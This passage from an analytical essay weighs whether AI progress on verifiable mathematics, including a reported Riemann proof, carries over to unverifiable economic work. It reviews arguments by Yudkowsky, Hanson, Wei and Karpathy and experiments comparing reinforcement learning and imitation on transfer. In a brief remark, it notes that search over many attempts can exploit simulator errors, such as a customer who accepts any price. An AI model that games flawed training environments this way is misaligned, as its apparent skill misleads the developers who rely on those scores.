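Eliezer Yudkowsky's narrower prediction covers only tasks that people can definitely test. His premises are that the methods behind the Riemann proof require a test but not a mathematical task, and that the proof shows how far these methods can go when a test is available.

Zvi writes in his post that one testable task is making AI better at making AI. He compares the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to a private company announcing that it has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the uranium is not an immediate danger, but the same production line may be able to enrich it further. Zvi also answers the objection that AI succeeds only on famous problems that happen to be easy for it, pointing out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as the warning sign to watch for.

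AI research offers an indirect way for gains in formal reasoning to carry over to tasks that have no test. If AI speeds up research on AI, people might sooner find training methods that work without a verifier. But researchers need some measure of what counts as a better AI. If they measure it mainly by mathematics and coding, faster research will mainly produce better mathematics and coding. To improve a model's advice to clients, they would need a good measure of advice, which they lack. Long tasks also slow this research. Brown observes that if a model thinks for a month, testing it takes a month.

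This objection doesn't affect Yudkowsky's claim about tasks with a good, quick test. The dispute about those tasks is mostly over how many there are and how much of the economy depends on them.

### General tricks or a library of skills

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that even explosive progress in mathematics and coding would soon spread to other jobs. In early November 2026, before the Riemann proof, he wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that a country would not get rich by training most of its people in mathematics and selling their advice to the world, because there is little demand for that advice and too little of the skill carries over to other professions. He did think a country might do fairly well by training students only in mathematics and then assigning the best of them to learn its most important jobs, because people who are good at mathematics tend to learn other hard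 things well.

Hanson thinks the dispute depends on how many dimensions intelligence has. If it consists of a few general ways of learning, an AI that has mastered them in mathematics could quickly learn to be an accountant or a nurse. If it consists of a large library of ways to do particular things, developers have to work on each field separately. Hanson thinks the second is more likely. In his view, all people inherit much the same library, and clever people have better brain hardware, which lets them use the library faster and more reliably. He concludes that an AI superhuman at mathematics would not learn most other tasks much faster, and that it would take decades to spread through the world economy.

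Hanson's account of clever people can also support the opposite conclusion. If better hardware makes a person better at everything, a larger or better-designed neural network might do the same for an AI, and language models have already absorbed much of the library from text. Hanson's conclusion therefore holds only if the recent gains came from practice at mathematics and coding, not from improvements to the model as a whole. Comparisons of many models across many tests are relevant because they show whether a general factor, a single underlying ability, accounts for most of the differences.

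He also cites the labour market. If AI had made programmers much more productive, he argues, the total wages paid to programmers should have risen noticeably, and they haven't. A reader replied under the post that many engineers had recognised the value of coding agents for only about a year, so firms had not yet made an annual hiring plan that took it into account. Another pointed out that colleagues have to understand and trust even good code before they accept it. These replies weaken the wage evidence, since slow adoption and a lack of ability would look the same in this year's wages, but they don't show that AI can learn other jobs.

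### Learning from feedback

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) explains why experience can produce confidence without skill. Feedback is accurate and plentiful in a kind environment, but poor, misleading or missing in a wicked one. The paper gives the example of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who became known for diagnosing typhoid fever before other doctors could see it. His diagnoses were always right because he felt patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which spread the disease.

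"The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments" calls an environment kind when the setting in which people learn matches the setting in which they use what they learned, apart from random error, and wicked when it doesn't. In its example, a manager hires people by a test score. She never sees how the rejected candidates would have performed, and if those she hires get excellent mentors, their success makes the test look better than it is. Hiring more people may not correct either error, since the gap between the two settings is systematic. The same comparison helps in thinking about transfer, because a model that learns on proofs and then works for a client has also changed settings.

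The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, applies a similar idea to machines. His "verifier's law" is that developers can train AI for a task more easily the more easily someone can check the answers. He lists five conditions:

- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking one takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the result of a check closely tracks the quality of the solution;
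- it is easy to rank solutions by quality, not just to pass or fail them.

Training a model by trial and error is hard when results take a long time to check. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether that is good for people in general. Andrej Karpathy's conditions for this kind of training, in *Verifiability*, include that the model must be able to start again from the same position after each attempt, which a negotiator cannot do with a real customer. For tasks that fail his conditions, Karpathy thinks developers have to rely on imitation, which he considers weaker, or hope that skills learned on other tasks carry over.

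The argument against transfer is that skill forms only where feedback is quick and accurate, and much economic work lacks such feedback, so models will remain poor at that work however good their proofs become. As stated, the premise that skill requires such feedback is too strong. Language models write good essays even though no verifier can grade an essay, and Hanson himself attributes this to the huge amount of human writing in their training data. Hogarth and colleagues' claim is about intuitive judgements, and a model that calculates an answer step by step may depend less on intuition. They also note that a changing environment can be kind if the pattern of change is learnable, as with the seasons.

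Wei's main evidence also has a weakness. He observes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers have proposed, and that nearly all popular ones are easy to verify. But he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks would have trouble becoming popular. His evidence therefore includes few tests of AI on tasks that are hard to verify.

The verifier's law, even if correct, applies only to tasks on which developers train a model directly, so it doesn't show that gains fail to transfer to other tasks. It does explain why transfer would be valuable, since transfer may be the only way to improve models on some tasks.

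### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Mathematicians publish most of what another mathematician needs. Adam Frank (2026) stresses in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* that people gave the AI systems both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. The unit distance result depended on earlier work, because every tool the model combined had already been published.

Few workplaces have a comparable record. A purchasing manager knows which supplier delivers late in August, and a nurse knows which patient says "fine" when in pain. A model cannot deduce either fact from a textbook, however well it reasons. Karpathy says AI lags on tasks that combine "real-world knowledge, state, context and common sense". State here means current conditions, such as what is in the warehouse today. New employees also lack this knowledge, but they pick it up over months and keep it.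 One reader who replied to Hanson thinks AI largely lacks the persistent memory to do so.

The best reply is that missing knowledge can often be obtained. A model acting as an agent can search old emails, query the stock system or ask the purchasing manager, and a firm can write down what its staff know. Better reasoning may help the agent work out which fact it is missing and who is likely to have it. Some knowledge will be harder to obtain. Stock levels are already in a database, but a nurse may never have put an impression of a patient into words. It is also unclear whether training on problems that state everything needed for a solution teaches a model to notice when something is missing.

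### Targets that react

The columnist in Mint objects that economies respond to predictions about them. A warning from the Reserve Bank of India that inflation will persist may raise bond yields and lead lenders to tighten credit before the bank changes its interest rate. Tighter credit can then reduce the inflation the bank predicted.

Policy changes cause a deeper problem, which economists call the Lucas critique. Suppose a central bank starts raising interest rates whenever food prices rise, but its model of the economy is based on data from years when it did not do this. In those years, a shopkeeper who saw food prices rise had no reason to expect more expensive loans. Once shopkeepers and borrowers learn the new rule, they change their prices and borrowing before the bank acts. Because the model is based on how people behaved under the old rule, it can be wrong about the effects of the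 new one. More data from the old period or faster calculation would not help.

People's reactions to a forecast also make it harder to judge the forecaster. 凤凰网's *AI抢走了数学家的快乐，经济学家却松了口气* (2026) summarises an example from Bloomberg Economics, in which an AI that everyone trusts predicts a recession. The central bank may cut rates sharply and prevent the recession, which would make a good forecast look wrong. Or markets may fall and consumers may stop spending, and the forecast would look right only because it caused the recession.

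The columnist concedes that an AI can try to model how people adapt. This works in simple cases. Suppose inflation would be 6% if the bank published nothing, and for each percentage point its forecast is above 4%, lenders tighten credit enough to lower inflation by half a point. A forecast of 6% would then lead to inflation of 5%, but a forecast of 5⅓% would be correct even though people reacted to it. To find that number, the bank has to know how strongly lenders react, which is an empirical fact that may change once lenders learn how the bank uses it.

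Human forecasters face the same reactions, so the argument shows that some predictions are hard for everyone, not that AI will do worse than the people it might replace. AI systems can also sometimes succeed against opponents who react, as they have in poker. However, poker has fixed rules and a computer can play millions of hands against itself, while a central bank cannot rerun last year with a different interest rate.

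### Five hundred attempts

A verifier can also increase what a model achieves without improving the model itself. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one correct proof in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. If Lean checks all 500, the user will receive a correct proof almost every time.

Without a verifier, the 500 attempts still contain about five correct answers, but nobody knows which they are. A user who picks an attempt at random has a 1% chance of being right, the same as with a single attempt.

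Success on problems with a verifier can therefore greatly overstate how well the same model does on an unchecked task. In this example, the same model succeeds 99% of the time with a verifier and 1% of the time without one. The gap is smaller when a model is usually right the first time, and a mathematics exam that scores a single answer avoids most of it. The gap matters most for open problems, where one correct proof is enough, whereas a payroll department needs the right answer every month. Wei makes a related point about AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many solutions to a problem and keeps the ones that score best. He says that for an unsolved scientific problem, it doesn't matter whether the method works on any other problem.

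The calculation also assumes that repeated attempts differ. If a model makes the same mistake each time, 500 attempts are no better than one. Epoch's test of open Erdős conjectures included both situations, since repeated attempts resolved some of the conjectures but left most unresolved.

Developers can try to replace the missing verifier with a second model that judges the answers. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones. Of the 500 attempts, it accepts about 4.5 correct answers and about 25 incorrect ones, so an accepted answer has roughly a 15% chance of being right. That is much better than 1% but far from 99%, and it stays near 15% with 5,000 attempts because the accepted correct and incorrect answers increase in proportion. When correct answers are rare, this chance depends more on how often the judge accepts incorrect answers than on how often it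 accepts correct ones. To reach even odds, the judge would have to accept fewer than 1% of the incorrect answers.

Rubrics, lists of points that a good answer should contain, can make a judge stricter. They work well if experts can say in advance what they want, but a model can cover every point on the list and still miss the one that matters to a particular client. Simulators make it easier to try things out. Hogarth and colleagues report that after watching a simulated process play out many times, people judged probabilities quite accurately on problems they usually get wrong. A simulated market or customer could give a model the same kind of practice. However, a search over thousands of attempts may find errors in the simulator, such as a customer who accepts any price after the third offer. Hanson says that physics simulators have so far brought only limited gains in tasks that involve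 the physical world.

### What each argument predicts

Most of these arguments are vague enough to fit almost any result unless someone says in advance what would count against them. The table gives a test for each one.

| Argument | Prediction | Result that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning is one skill | A model with extra training in mathematics beats an equally trained copy on practical tasks that contain no mathematics | The two copies score the same |
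| The methods are general-purpose | When developers apply the olympiad methods to work that is hard to grade, experts who don't know which model they are judging prefer the results | After years of such training, clear gains appear only in mathematics and code |
| AI masters whatever has a test (Yudkowsky) | Tasks with a cheap, decisive test improve quickly in every field, including AI research | Such tasks stall outside mathematics and code despite heavy training |
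| Intelligence has many dimensions (Hanson) | A model that is superhuman at mathematics needs nearly as much training to learn a new job as a weaker model does | It learns most new jobs from far fewer examples |
| Skill needs feedback | Among tasks equally common in the training text, models improve least where feedback is slow or misleading | They improve just as much there |
| Knowledge is local and unwritten | Giving a model the firm's missing facts helps more than replacing it with one that is better at mathematics | The better mathematician does as well without the facts |
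| Targets react | AI has a smaller lead over human experts on forecasts that move markets than on forecasts nobody acts on | Its lead is equally large on both |
| A verifier rescues rare successes | More attempts raise scores on checked tasks and leave unchecked ones almost flat | Scores on unchecked tasks rise as fast |

Yudkowsky's claim and the feedback argument both imply rapid progress on testable tasks, so that result would support both. They differ on AI research, where Yudkowsky expects gains to lead to further gains. Hanson disagrees more directly with those who see reasoning as one skill, but comparing finished products cannot show who is right, because developers may also have trained the model that is better at mathematics on more examples of everything else.

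## Experiments that train on mathematics and test elsewhere

Since mid-2025, several research groups have tested whether extra training in mathematics improves a model's performance on non-mathematical tasks. They use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. The models are small, and the tests are mostly questions with known answers. But because the researchers control the training, they can show what caused a gain.

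### Imitation and reinforcement on the same problems

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested more than 20 open-weight models that other developers had trained to reason. In most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other fields. The training method mattered more than the model's size or family. On tasks that need little reasoning, each of the nine models listed as trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had got worse on average, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning had improved.

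Those models also differed in their training data, so the researchers ran their own experiment. They collected 47,000 mathematics problems with known answers and used them to train copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model that had been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. One copy learned to imitate solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The researchers kept only the solutions that ended in the right answer. Another copy learned by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), making 16 attempts at each problem and earning a reward when the final answer was correct. Both copies went through the problems about one and a half times.

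The reinforcement method, called GRPO, gives each attempt a weight that sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages it. The weight is the attempt's reward minus the average reward for all attempts at that problem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

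The scores below are percentages. The imitation column is for the copy that learned from solutions with long visible reasoning.

| Test | What it contains | Starting model | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Competition-style problems | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2024 | A hard school competition | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | The next year's competition | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
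| OlympiadBench | Olympiad problems | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Multiple-choice questions about planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Exams for healthcare specialists | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
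| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | Spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement on mathematics alone raised every score in the table. Imitation produced almost the same gains on three of the four mathematics tests, but made the model worse at programming and healthcare exams, and much worse on the last four tests.

To summarise such results, Huan and colleagues defined a transferability index. For each group of tests, they compute the average relative gain, and then divide the gain outside mathematics by the gain in mathematics:

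gain = average over the group's tests of (new score − old score) / old score

index = 100 × gain in the other group / gain in mathematics

The reinforcement copy's relative gains on the four mathematics tests are 3.28, 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, which average 1.759. Its relative gains on the last four tests in the table are 1.82, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.14, which average 0.516. Its index is therefore 100 × 0.516 / 1.759, or 29.3. The imitation copy's index is −41.2.

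CoQA accounts for 88% of the non-mathematical gain. Without it, the index would fall from 29.3, or almost a third of the progress in mathematics, to about 5. Gains are measured relative to the starting score, so a rise from 10.0 to 28.2 on CoQA counts as 182%, while a rise from 67.7 to 74.0 on MC-TACO counts as only 9%. CoQA's starting score of 10.0 is also suspiciously low for a large model that only has to answer questions about a passage in front of it. The model may have understood the passage but put its answer in the wrong form.

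The planning test has the same problem. If its questions have four options, guessing would score 25%, yet the starting model scored 10.7%. After training, all the copies scored between 65% and 70%, including a second imitation copy that had barely improved at mathematics. That copy's index for reasoning outside mathematics is 741.5, far above the others, because it gained much more on the planning test than in mathematics, even though its programming score fell. For the two copies in the table, the published scores give indices on this group of tests of about 84 for reinforcement and 86 for imitation, but the paper reports 79.6 and 68.6. Without the planning test, the indices are about 15 for reinforcement and roughly zero for imitation. The individual scores therefore support a modest advantage for reinforcement, but the index is a poor measure of its size.

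### Why imitation did more damage

Reinforcement learning changes a model less than imitation does, because the model learns from text it produced itself. If it solves a problem in 4 of 16 attempts, training only has to make answers like those four more common. In imitation, the text comes from another model and may contain phrases and ways of checking a result that the learner would almost never have produced. Training then has to change many probabilities, including some that affect answers about other subjects.

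Huan and colleagues measured these changes with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token and grows as the probabilities differ. On prompts from the instruction-following test, the divergence from the starting model was 0.019 after reinforcement and 0.283 for the second imitation copy, which had learned from shorter solutions. The researchers also asked the models to write a resignation email. The model trained by reinforcement ranked 14 tokens in the email differently from the starting model, while the one trained by imitation on long reasoning ranked 158 differently, including "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively".

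The imitation copy may therefore have kept much of its knowledge but stopped answering directly. Its score of 2.3% for spotting invented facts also suggests this, since guessing yes or no would be right about half the time. The difference would matter little to a customer, because a model that surrounds a short answer with pages of deliberation isn't much use. But a little further training on instructions might correct the way the model answers sooner than it could restore lost knowledge.

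Another of the researchers' measurements fits their explanation less well. They reduced the models' internal activity to two dimensions and measured how far its centre moved during training. On the tests that need little reasoning, the average shift was nearly the same for reinforcement (36.9) and imitation on long reasoning (38.2), so the size of the shift cannot explain why the average scores on those tests were 53.2% for reinforcement and 21.1% for imitation.

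The experiment also did not control for every difference between the two methods. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, was fifty times higher for imitation. A higher rate could itself move a model further from where it started, though equal rates would not have made the methods equivalent. The version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives a more precise explanation after further experiments. It concludes that the decisive factor is whether the training text comes from the model itself, which is called on-policy training, and that supervised learning can also transfer if it meets this condition.

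*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, another paper at the same conference, challenges the idea that imitation necessarily damages other abilities. In its experiments, performance in other fields fell early in training, then recovered and finally improved, so a researcher who stopped too soon would see only the fall. The outcome also depended on the quality of the solutions and the ability of the starting model. Huan and colleagues trained their imitation copy for one and a half passes, which may have been too few, though nobody has shown that longer training would have restored its other abilities.

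A narrower experiment shows that training a model to imitate examples can damage a closely related skill. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) made false statements by removing one condition from a true theorem. For example, a continuous function on a closed interval is always bounded, but the claim is false without "closed", because 1/x grows without limit between 0 and 1. They trained Qwen3-4B to imitate 1,000 counterexamples to such statements, then tested it on 347 true theorems. The share it recognised as true fell from 27% to zero. Having seen only false statements in training, the model now produced a "counterexample" to every theorem.

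Reinforcement learning repaired this, although it too used only false statements. One reward gave credit only when the statement's conclusion failed for the proposed example, whether or not the example met the other conditions. After training with it, the model recognised 65% of the true theorems. A second reward also gave partial credit for meeting those conditions, and the model trained with it recognised 34%. Both versions found counterexamples 50% of the time, so results on the training task alone gave no reason to prefer either.

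### Changing the questions and the reward separately

Mathematics training usually differs from training for conversation in both the questions and the method of scoring answers. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, each for 15 passes over 5,000 prompts. Each run took about three hours on eight graphics processors.

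The prompts came from three collections. The first contained competition mathematics problems, such as finding the probability that a number made by shuffling the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7 is odd. The second contained questions from the web with known answers, mostly in science and engineering but also in business, economics and history. The third contained chatbot requests with no single right answer, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

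For both kinds of reward, the aim of training has the same general form:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β × KL(new model, starting model)

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's response and r is its reward. The second term penalizes moving away from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In RLVR, r is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. With a reward model, r is the score that model gives the entire response without using a reference answer. Developers often include the penalty when they use a reward model, but Yin and colleagues set β to zero in every run so that only the reward and the prompts differed.

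The programming test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short tasks. The conversation test was AlpacaEval, in which another language model compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The score is the percentage of comparisons won, adjusted so that answers don't win merely by being longer. Arena-Hard works similarly but uses harder requests.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
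|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
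| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training a copy of the model on mathematics with a verifier raised its programming score by 24 points. On AlpacaEval, that copy scored less than half as high as the copy trained on chat. The chat-trained copy almost matched the mathematics-trained copy on MATH500, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. The mathematics-trained copy kept a small lead only on AIME, which has the hardest of these problems.

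The verifier's reward explains much of the asymmetry. The answer to the question about shuffled digits is 3/4, because the number is odd whenever it ends in 3, 5 or 7. A verifier gives full marks to any response that ends in 3/4, whether its explanation is helpful or unreadable, so training gives the model no incentive to explain well. A reward model scores the explanation too. Yin and colleagues suggest that it may also favour correct reasoning, because people tend to prefer correct answers. A model could then improve at mathematics without anyone checking its results.

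However, changing the reward alone doesn't help much. Switching from the verifier to the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval with mathematics prompts and 12.7 with web questions, and chat prompts raised the score further. One correct answer to a competition problem can't be much more useful than another, so a model learns little from these problems even when a reward model scores its answers.

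Using a verifier with questions from a wider range of subjects did not appear to improve conversation more than training on mathematics did. The developers of General-Reasoner, another openly available model built on Qwen3-4B-Base, trained it on about 230,000 web questions, 46 times as many prompts as in each of these runs, and had a second model check the answers. Yin and colleagues measured it at 30.3 on AlpacaEval, almost exactly the score of their mathematics copy.

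The conversation scores depend partly on which language model judges the answers. When the researchers replaced Qwen2-72B with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the mathematics copy's AlpacaEval score dropped from 29.9 to 8.9 and the chat copy's from 61.2 to 21.9. The absolute scores therefore mean little by themselves, but the chat copy scored higher under both judges, so the asymmetry doesn't come from using one particular judge.

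### Gains that other training also produces

Mathematics training raised the HumanEval score from 58.5 to 82.9, but the copy trained on chat scored 82.3, a difference of one task out of 164. The gain over the starting model is not strong evidence of transfer to programming, because that comparison lacks an active control group, as did most of the chess studies. Chat is an imperfect control because about a quarter of its prompts concerned technology and computing. But the web collection contained almost no programming, and the copy trained on it with a verifier scored 84.2.

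Part of this common gain probably comes from learning how to respond. The model's HumanEval score dropped to 7.3 after one pass through the mathematics prompts and was 81.1 after five. It is very unlikely that the model forgot how to program and then relearned it from competition mathematics. Yin and colleagues think the early scores mostly reflect how quickly each copy picked up the expected format. Before mathematics training, the larger Qwen3-8B-Base also scored much lower on HumanEval than the 4B model, 32.9 against 58.5, so the test was measuring something besides programming ability. After training, the 8B model scored 87.2.

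A similar effect appears in conversation. On Arena-Hard, the starting model hit the 4,096-token limit in 26% of its responses, and mathematics training reduced that to 3%. A model that finishes more of its answers will win more comparisons, even if the content is no better. This is a real improvement, but a developer could get it from almost any further training.

Better formatting explains little of the improvement on mathematics itself. Yin and colleagues classified the errors on MATH500 and found that reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of problems to 19.6% after mathematics training, while correct answers with bad formatting fell only from 1.8% to 0.6%. They counted endlessly repetitive responses as reasoning errors, so some of this improvement may also come from the model learning to stop.

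The models that companies sell have already been trained to follow instructions. Yin and colleagues repeated four of their runs on a small model of this kind, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised its HumanEval score only from 54.9 to 56.7 and its AlpacaEval score from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat training with a reward model still raised AlpacaEval to 35.1. The smaller transfer from mathematics may not be due to the earlier instruction training alone, because this model also learned less mathematics, gaining only three points on MATH500, and comes from a different family. Still, a company that already has a working assistant should expect smaller gains from such training than those reported for raw models.

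### Law, finance, tables and puzzles

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to professional work by including legal, financial and medical questions in its tests. It compared 18 open-weight models with the models they were built from. Developers had used reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming or both to train 14 of the 18. Across all 18, accuracy rose by 2.87 points on the kinds of task used in training and fell by 3.19 points on others. These results are much less favourable than those from raw models, which may be partly because nearly all the starting models here could already follow basic instructions.

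Results for individual models varied widely around the average. DeepScaleR and STILL-3 were both trained on mathematics from the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting point. DeepScaleR gained 5.1 points on mathematics and 1.7 on everything else, while STILL-3 improved at mathematics and got significantly worse elsewhere. Knowing that a model was trained on mathematics is evidently not enough to predict how its performance in other fields will change. One of the most extreme cases was a model trained on programming, which gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 in others.

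Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from one area: mathematics, programming, or questions in other subjects that require knowledge and reasoning. Training on mathematics improved programming, and vice versa, but the gains did not carry over to the knowledge-based questions, which include some on law, finance and medicine. The copy trained on knowledge-based questions improved at mathematics and programming but did not reliably get better at other knowledge-based subjects. The pattern was the same with another reinforcement learning algorithm, longer training and a different starting model.

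Yin and colleagues found the same asymmetry with chat. Transfer is weaker from mathematics to other fields, which is the direction that matters for economic work. One plausible reason is that questions about finance or medicine often contain a calculation or a deduction, so practice on them also exercises some mathematical skills, while competition problems rarely require deciding which of two conflicting documents to believe.

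Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, offer a different explanation, based on a model's pretraining text. They trained copies of two base models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, each on 3,000 examples from one of six areas. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training examples came from another area. Performance on logic puzzles, predicting a program's output and answering questions about tables improved meaningfully only when the examples came from the same area. The researchers point out that mathematics, programming and science are common in pretraining text, while the other three are rarer. Reinforcement learning in one area could then bring out abilities the model already had in another, but the model would need direct practice to develop abilities it lacked.

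If that is right, apparent transfer from mathematics may be due more to pretraining than to the mathematics. Cheng and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which models improved even when they were rewarded for wrong or random answers, or trained on a single example. Such training can hardly have taught them new mathematics. By the same reasoning, training on mathematics might help a model write a common kind of business letter but not follow a firm's own way of recording returned goods, which no pretraining text describes. Nobody has tested this prediction. The nearest evidence is the result for tables, since many office jobs involve reading a table and working out an answer.

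Their experiments also bear on whether harder mathematics would transfer better. Keeping only suitably difficult examples improved performance in the field used for training but reduced transfer to other fields. These were problems that small models can learn to solve, so the result may not hold for research mathematics. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the most difficult problems teach the most general skills.

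Transfer is easier to find when both tasks are formal. Reasoning Gym is a collection of more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the solutions. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) used it to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with three billion parameters. Training on algorithmic puzzles raised the model's algebra score from 24% to 53% and its geometry score from 1% to 23%. Training on games also raised its algebra score. But training on algebra lowered its score on visual-pattern puzzles written as text from 6.5% to 4.2%.

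*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, by Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, also examines how practice on puzzles carries over to mathematics, using a seven-billion-parameter model that was not trained on mathematics problems after pretraining. In Reasoning Gym, even the gains within mathematics varied with the test and the model. Training on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems raised Qwen's score by 9.7 points on a standard mathematics test, but by only half a point, which is within the margin of error, on another test with easier word problems. A comparable Llama model gained 1.1 and 0.5 points on the same two tests.

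### Small models and tidy tests

The tests in these experiments differ greatly from most paid work. In the law, finance and medicine tests, someone has already written the question and decided on the answer. The chat requests have no fixed answer, but a judge scores each response immediately, and no customer acts on the advice. Yin and colleagues tested only single responses and left long tasks with many steps to future research. Huan and colleagues used a planning test made up of multiple-choice questions about plans, so the model didn't have to carry one out.

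Most of these models also had no tools. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) makes this criticism of earlier studies, including those by Huan, Hu, Cheng and their colleagues, and trains models that can call tools while they reason. Tools could matter a great deal for transfer, since a test without them may miss both a useful gain in deciding what to look up and new failures, such as trusting the wrong record.

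The experiments provide little evidence about the effect of model size. Yin and colleagues found the same asymmetry in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Cheng and colleagues saw similar patterns at 7 and 32 billion, so the results are less likely to be a quirk of one very small model. Still, none of these models could have contributed much to the proofs of 2026. Yin and colleagues also limited each training response to 3,072 tokens, about the length of a long essay, so the model had little chance to practise persistence or to abandon a failing approach after hours of work. If such habits are what carries over from research mathematics to other jobs, experiments with responses this short would miss them.

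Companies also train their leading models on many kinds of task together, which can conceal the source of an ability. In one of Yin and colleagues' mixed runs, a copy trained on half mathematics and half chat, with one reward model for both, scored 78.6 on MATH500 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval. Replacing the chat prompts with more mathematics lowered the AlpacaEval score to 34.3, so the higher score depended on the chat prompts. Someone who saw only the mixed model might wrongly conclude that its mathematics had made it a better assistant.

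The order of training matters too. When Yin and colleagues trained a 4B model on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat with a reward model, it scored 83.2 on MATH500, the highest of any 4B run, and 48.8 on AlpacaEval. In the reverse order, the scores were 80.4 and 52.2. *When Domains Interact* (2026) also reports order effects in reinforcement learning across mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. The companies behind the 2026 proofs have not published a run that left mathematics out and used the same computing power on other tasks, so outsiders must rely on indirect evidence from the scores of finished models.

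## Whether models that lead in mathematics also lead in practical work

Comparing the published scores of finished models shows whether the leaders in mathematics also lead in practical tasks. Researchers usually study such patterns with factor analysis, which psychologists developed to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

### One general ability and many specific ones

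The simplest version is the one-factor model:

score on task j = λ_j × g + s_j

Here g is the AI model's general ability, and s_j is whatever helps it on task j alone, such as practice on similar questions. The loading λ_j measures how strongly the task depends on general ability. All scores are in standard deviations, so a score of 1 is one standard deviation above the average of the models compared.

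Suppose a mathematics test has a loading of 0.8 on a factor shared across tasks, and an office task has a loading of 0.6. If the parts of the scores specific to each task are unrelated, the two scores will have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, across models. If a developer then releases a model that scores 2 standard deviations higher in mathematics than its predecessor, the predicted gain on the office task depends on how much of the mathematical gain came from the shared factor and how much was specific to mathematics.

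| Source of the gain in mathematics | Rise in g | Predicted gain on the office task |
|---|---|---|
| All from general ability | 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 | 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 |
| Half general, half specific | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75 |
| All specific to mathematics | 0 | 0 |

The correlation of 0.48 among earlier models is compatible with all three rows. It describes how those models differed from one another, and a model trained much more heavily on mathematics may differ from them in another way. g stands for anything that raises many scores together, including a larger budget, so it need not be a single skill.

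### How closely the rankings agree

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in one field therefore predicts its rank in another field almost as well as it predicts its rank on a second benchmark in the same field. Some pairs had only five models in common, so individual correlations are imprecise.

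This agreement led Epoch to combine 39 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model has a capability, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and a computer finds the values that best reproduce the published results:

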